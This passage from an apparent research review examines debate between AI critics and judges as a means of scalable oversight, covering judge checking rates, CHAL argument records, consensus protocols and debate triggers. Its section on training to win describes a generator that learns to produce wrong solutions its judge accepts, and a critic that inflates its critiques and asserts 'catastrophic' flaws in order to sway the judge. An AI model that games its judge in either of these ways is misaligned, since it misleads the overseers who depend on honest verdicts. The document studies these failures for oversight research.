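Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

On one programming problem, the judge did check the critique. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum comes from a root with n − 1 leaves, which gives n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1, but the generator's program rejected only sums below n. When the judge saw only the program, it repeated the sample inputs from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried three nodes and a sum of 3. The program built a tree whose subtree sizes added up to 5, so the judge rejected the program.

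Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed an equally good objection and accepted an incorrect program with 99% confidence. The program printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic had identified that input as a failure, though it wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge replied that the program had a special case for n = 0, which it did not. Running the program on that input would have revealed the error.

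Elasky and colleagues measured how common each behaviour was by having Claude Opus read correct verdicts and label whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, the judges did their own checking in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and in 16% when it saw just the critic's first message. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53% in full debates. No person checked the labels, but a few labelling errors could not explain a drop from 82% to 31%.

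The experiment cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because the same pairings failed to meet both. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen judges checked less, and their critics were no better than the judges working alone.

Other results favour the critic's skill as the explanation. On the same code debates, a 122B judge scored 0.801 from answers alone, compared with 0.661 for the 35B judge, but their scores on full debates were almost the same (0.837 and 0.833). Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033 with the larger judge. Part of the original lead also came from an instruction in the judge's prompt to distrust the generator's defence. With a simpler prompt, the lead fell to 0.073 for the 35B judge and to 0.019 for the 122B judge, and the 0.019 lead could be due to chance.

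Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A developer could therefore get nearly the same verdicts by asking the critic alone. The reason to keep the judge is that the developer may trust an older, weaker model more than the one under review. But that reason holds only if the judge can overrule a critic that is wrong.

In the June 2026 version of their post, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the larger Qwen judge was likely "just rubber stamping" the critic. The judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, though questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the high rate of checking, unless much of that checking consisted of working through the critic's argument and agreeing with it.

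A judge from another model family might be more independent. A reader suggested testing this, and Elasky and colleagues replied that they would run the test within days, but they do not appear to have published results by early October 2026. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that open models judging pairs of answers favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This preference could bias the verdict if only the critic or only the generator belonged to the judge's family.

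### Critics that train to win

The debaters in these experiments had no training in debate, and their critic was free to agree. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained both sides to win. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic on competition maths, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

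Without a critic, the generator learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

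The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold and capitals to insist that there was a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

They accept a critic that lies because they discard it after training and keep only the generator. The same critic would be harmful in a loop that revises answers. It is rewarded for defeating the answer whether or not the answer is right, so it would object to correct drafts too.

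Rebuttals may also help more under this kind of pressure. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the generator learned to fool it sooner, but adding a rebuttal round offset this. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that longer debates were harder to exploit when debaters wrote several speeches and kept the one that worked best on the judge. Elasky and colleagues limit their finding about rebuttals to models that are not being trained.

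### Rulings that the loser has to record

A judge that decides only whether an answer is right does not settle which objections were valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations a scientific paper does not mention. After an exchange between a skeptic and the paper's side, a moderator rules each concern valid, deflected or unclear. A panel then sees only the concerns ruled valid. It can still reject these as false alarms, but it cannot restore a good objection that the moderator wrongly excluded.

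Giovannelli and Kent's system, CHAL, goes further and requires an agent that loses a ruling to add the weakness to a structured record of its position, so the agent cannot simply ignore the objection, as a generator in an ordinary loop can. The record also contains the agent's thesis and the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions behind it, along with counterarguments and open uncertainties. An adjudicator scores the arguments separately for logic and ethics and combines the scores using weights set by the user. Giovannelli and Kent designed CHAL for defeasible questions, on which a better argument could in principle defeat any position.

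The record also carries the damage through to the conclusion. Each claim has a strength between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed that of the weakest item it depends on. With n claims and the default settings, the strength of the thesis is

average claim strength × n / (n + 1)

Suppose a thesis rests on claims with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Its strength is their mean times 3/4, or 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525. If an opponent then shows that an assumption behind the strongest claim deserves a strength of only 0.3, that claim also drops to 0.3, and the thesis drops to 0.40.

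A weakness of the formula is that any new claim stronger than the thesis raises the thesis's strength, because the formula is equivalent to dividing the sum of the strengths by n + 1. In the example, an agent could add an unrelated claim with a strength of 0.5 and bring the thesis back up to 0.42 without answering the objection. The system also shows the agent how much it would gain from adding a claim or retracting its weakest one. Giovannelli and Kent rely on later cross-examination to expose inflated strengths.

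Their experiments varied the participants and the adjudicator's values. The adjudicator's values determined the overall direction in which the agents' beliefs moved, and a more varied group refined every participant's beliefs. These results show that the rulings influenced the agents, but not that the rulings were right. Such questions have no answer key, and if an objection wins under one ethical system and loses under another, the ruling depends on which system the user chose.

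### Objections that need an answer

A group of agents can also settle objections by a procedure that gives no single agent the final decision. The two obvious procedures are crude. Giving every agent a veto means one false alarm can block an output, while averaging the agents' scores means enough approval from the others can outweigh an objection to a fatal flaw.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, looked for something in between. Under their protocol, an objection counts only if it is concrete and checkable. It then stands until the objector withdraws it or acknowledges that someone has answered it.

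They tried this on six designs for Byzantine consensus, a way for computers to agree on a result even if some of them are faulty or dishonest. Such a design should work as long as fewer than a third of the computers misbehave. A concrete objection might describe four computers, one of which sends conflicting votes to the others, and show the steps by which two honest computers reach different results. Those steps would be the objection's witness, since anyone could follow them. "This looks fragile" would not count as an objection because it has no witness.

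Six agents, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, assessed the designs. The first version of the protocol accepted two designs. After the system made one controlled change to its own rules, it accepted three. The increase is one design in a single run, which De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz report as 50% without claiming statistical significance.

The number of accepted designs is also weak evidence of the quality of the decisions. The researchers assumed from the start that all six designs met the basic requirements, so a rule that accepted everything would have scored six. Testing whether the protocol separates valid objections from false alarms would have required designs with known flaws. The researchers present the study as evidence that such a protocol can be built and audited, and it supports no stronger claim.

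Requiring the objector to acknowledge an answer could fail in two ways that this experiment was not designed to detect. A stubborn objector can refuse every answer, which turns its objection back into a veto. An objector that gives way too easily, like the critic behind Qiu and Gill's false consensus, can acknowledge an answer that does not address its objection.

### When to start a debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers run an audit before deploying a debate. Developers can use a sample of answers known to be right or wrong to test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either test fails, the debate will probably use more compute with little benefit.

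Debate is wasted on questions that one model already answers reliably. *SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts a debate only when there are signs of trouble. It checks for a mismatch between the model's confidence and the likelihood of its answer, and for answers that disagree in meaning.

SELENE also replaces the single judge. It evaluates the answers under several paraphrased prompts and combines the results, taking into account the evidence and how much the evaluations vary. This makes the verdict less dependent on the wording of one prompt.

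Verma and colleagues tested the system on BoolQ, the reading test CosmosQA and an internal set of questions. They report that the two parts together cut token use by nearly 50% and improved accuracy and calibration. An ordinary trigger can save that much. If a single answer uses one unit of tokens, a debate uses five more and the trigger selects 30% of questions, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 units per question, compared with six if every question goes to debate. Like Zhang's gate, the trigger can also keep right answers from being changed.

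Other systems use different signs of doubt. *iMAD* (2025) has one model answer, argue against its own answer and report its confidence in each side. *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a paragraph-labelling system that starts a debate if the two best labels have almost equal scores, if its two methods disagree about the type of paragraph, or if the candidate labels overlap. Three small models then exchange one round of rebuttals. They can choose only among labels that an earlier search retrieved, so the debate cannot correct an error in that search.

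All these triggers depend on detectable doubt, so they will tend to miss answers that are wrong but consistent and confident. Jiang and colleagues found many such answers among the errors that survived ten rounds of feedback. A developer can estimate how many such errors a trigger misses by sending a random sample of the skipped questions to debate and checking the results against known answers.
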